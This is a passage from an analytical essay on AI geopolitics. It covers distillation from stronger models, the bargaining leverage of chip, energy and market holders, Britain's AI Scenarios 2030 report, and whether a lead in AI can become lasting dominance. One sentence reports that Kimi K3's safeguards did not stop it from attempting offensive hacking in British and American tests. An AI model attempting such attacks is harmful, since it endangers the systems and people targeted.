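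Judging by the known numbers, copying from stronger models is more likely to be one factor among several than the main reason. At 2,000 tokens each, the 29 million exchanges would total 58 billion tokens, while DeepSeek has generated trillions of tokens of training material from mathematics problems alone. However, a token from a stronger model may be as useful as many ordinary ones, and undetected copying would add to the total.

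The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. This is plausible because American developers try to block hacking requests, so their models' outputs would contain few good examples to learn from. But the hacking score rose from 33% to 81% in three months with Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. This suggests that Moonshot can improve quickly where there is little to copy, though it doesn't rule out copying.

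Developers could make distillation much harder by keeping their best models internal, but their government would then lose the leverage that comes from having foreign customers.

### Countries that build no frontier models

Many countries without a frontier model have something that the companies building these models need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory in AI chips. Norway and the Gulf states have energy for data centres. Britain has the patient records of a national health service, and the European Union has a market of about 450 million people.

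Withholding some of these assets would put pressure on other states only slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and it could take years for the world's supply of computing power to suffer much. An American cut-off would affect Dutch firms the same day. The United States also watches closely where the machines go. The Center for AI Safety notes that the US commerce secretary has reportedly raised with ASML a concern that China has one of the company's most advanced machines.

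A large market gives states less leverage when computing power is scarce. If Europe refused to buy from Anthropic, the company could sell much of the same capacity elsewhere, at least while demand exceeds supply. Energy is a more useful bargaining tool in those conditions, because developers need sites with enough power for their next data centres.

A country with its own computing power can run an open-weight model if a foreign provider cuts it off. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 38 H100 chips, so almost any government could afford to run a single copy, but serving a whole economy would take many thousands of chips. If a country had enough for only half of its needs, a fallback worth 6 would be worth about 3, and its concession in the first bargaining example would rise from 2 to 3.5. It could reduce the loss by reserving the chips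 for its most valuable uses. Buying chips also makes a country depend on their suppliers, but chips it already owns are much harder to take away than access to a model.

Open-weight models also carry risks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the British and American tests, and anyone can download it. A country that relies on Chinese models also needs the Chinese government to keep allowing new releases. Amazon's Ergo is an American alternative, but using it means about three more months' delay.

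Countries can gain bargaining power by forming an alliance, because the other side loses more if they all refuse a deal. Suppose two countries each make half of an essential chip component, and the supplier of frontier AI would lose 1 unit if either withheld its half but 10 if both did. If each country gains 17 from access and the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, a country bargaining alone concedes 8. Bargaining together, the two countries concede 12, or 6 each. The threat works only if neither accepts a better offer to make a separate deal. The EU has joined Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, but the United States leads it, so membership is more likely to improve Europe's access than its bargaining power with Washington.

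### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

Three days after the American order to Anthropic, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five scenarios combine different outcomes for six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who has access to it and how well countries cooperate. The report doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their policies against them.

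| Scenario | What AI can do | Who controls the best models | Position of countries such as Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many digital workflows, but skilled people remain better at open-ended work | American companies, with a narrow lead | Cheap models and small economic gains |
| Open Frontier | Much the same as in Slow Burn | Many companies and countries | Less dependent on the United States, but exposed to Chinese standards |
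| Augmented Growth | Most tasks a remote worker could do | Several American companies | Strong growth and safety standards shared with allies |
| Transformation Economy | Most tasks a remote worker could do | Two American companies | Profits go abroad, and access can depend on political alignment |
| Take-Off | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than experts | A partnership between the US government and American companies, with China close behind | Close allies get access months after Washington, and Britain loses influence |

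In the Transformation Economy scenario, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the leading models. At METR's recent rate of progress, the leading models could then complete tasks 32 times as long as open-weight models can, or six times as long at the slower rate. Today, the leading models can complete tasks less than twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro can. Model access in December 2026 therefore looks more like the Open Frontier scenario. Washington's conduct in June, however, was closer to the Take-Off scenario, in which Washington decides who may use the best models and when.

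Open Frontier also warns against treating open-weight models as a route to independence. In that scenario, Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and China uses other countries' reliance on them to gain influence.

The two slower scenarios assume that AI will still be poor at producing novel insights in 2030, but it is already no longer poor at this in mathematics. This does not make the scenarios' account of access and trade obsolete, because the Government Office for Science warns that the real future will combine elements of several scenarios.

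### Whether a lead can become lasting dominance

A lead lasts if the leader keeps improving faster than its rivals. Suppose two countries start level, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months in one and every seven months in the other. After two years the first country's AI can complete tasks about nine times as long, and after four years about 90 times as long. If both improve at the same rate, a seven-month lead stays at seven months.

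China has kept pace so far, with a lag of between four and 14 months since 2023. The latest estimates for its open-weight models are four months or less. This record includes only the first months in which AI noticeably sped up AI research, so it can't rule out an intelligence explosion in one country, which is the strongest reason to think that a lead of a few months could become permanent.

Theft could shorten a lead suddenly. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The Associated Press reports in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) that a jury convicted Ding in January of stealing AI trade secrets and economic espionage, but a judge later dismissed the espionage charges. According to the State Department, Ding had claimed that his company could replicate Google's computing infrastructure. The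 case shows that rivals can obtain secrets, but not that they narrowed the gap by doing so. Stolen model weights would probably help a rival more than trade secrets, since it would get a finished model, though not the chips to run it widely.

Imitation is slower and harder to prevent. Rivals learn from published papers, from former employees and from simply knowing that something is possible, even without access to the model.

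Slow diffusion reduces the economic value of a lead in AI capability. A model that is seven months ahead makes little difference to organisations that need years to adapt, and a country that is behind in developing AI can overtake the leader by adopting it faster. In Slow Burn, China gains on the United States through its strength in manufacturing and large-scale deployment.

Security is the exception, because one agency can use a discovery before any business does. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency confirmed the finding after the Americans briefed it. Britain learned of it as an ally, and could not have discovered the US lead by comparing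 public models.

Even with such an advantage, the United States would find it hard to do without its rivals and partners. American AI depends on chips made in Taiwanese factories with Dutch machines, and American industry still needs Chinese rare earths. China exports a growing volume of AI-related goods. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI. Either government could break that agreement within weeks, but replacing TSMC or China's rare-earth industry would take years, even with better AI to design the replacement.
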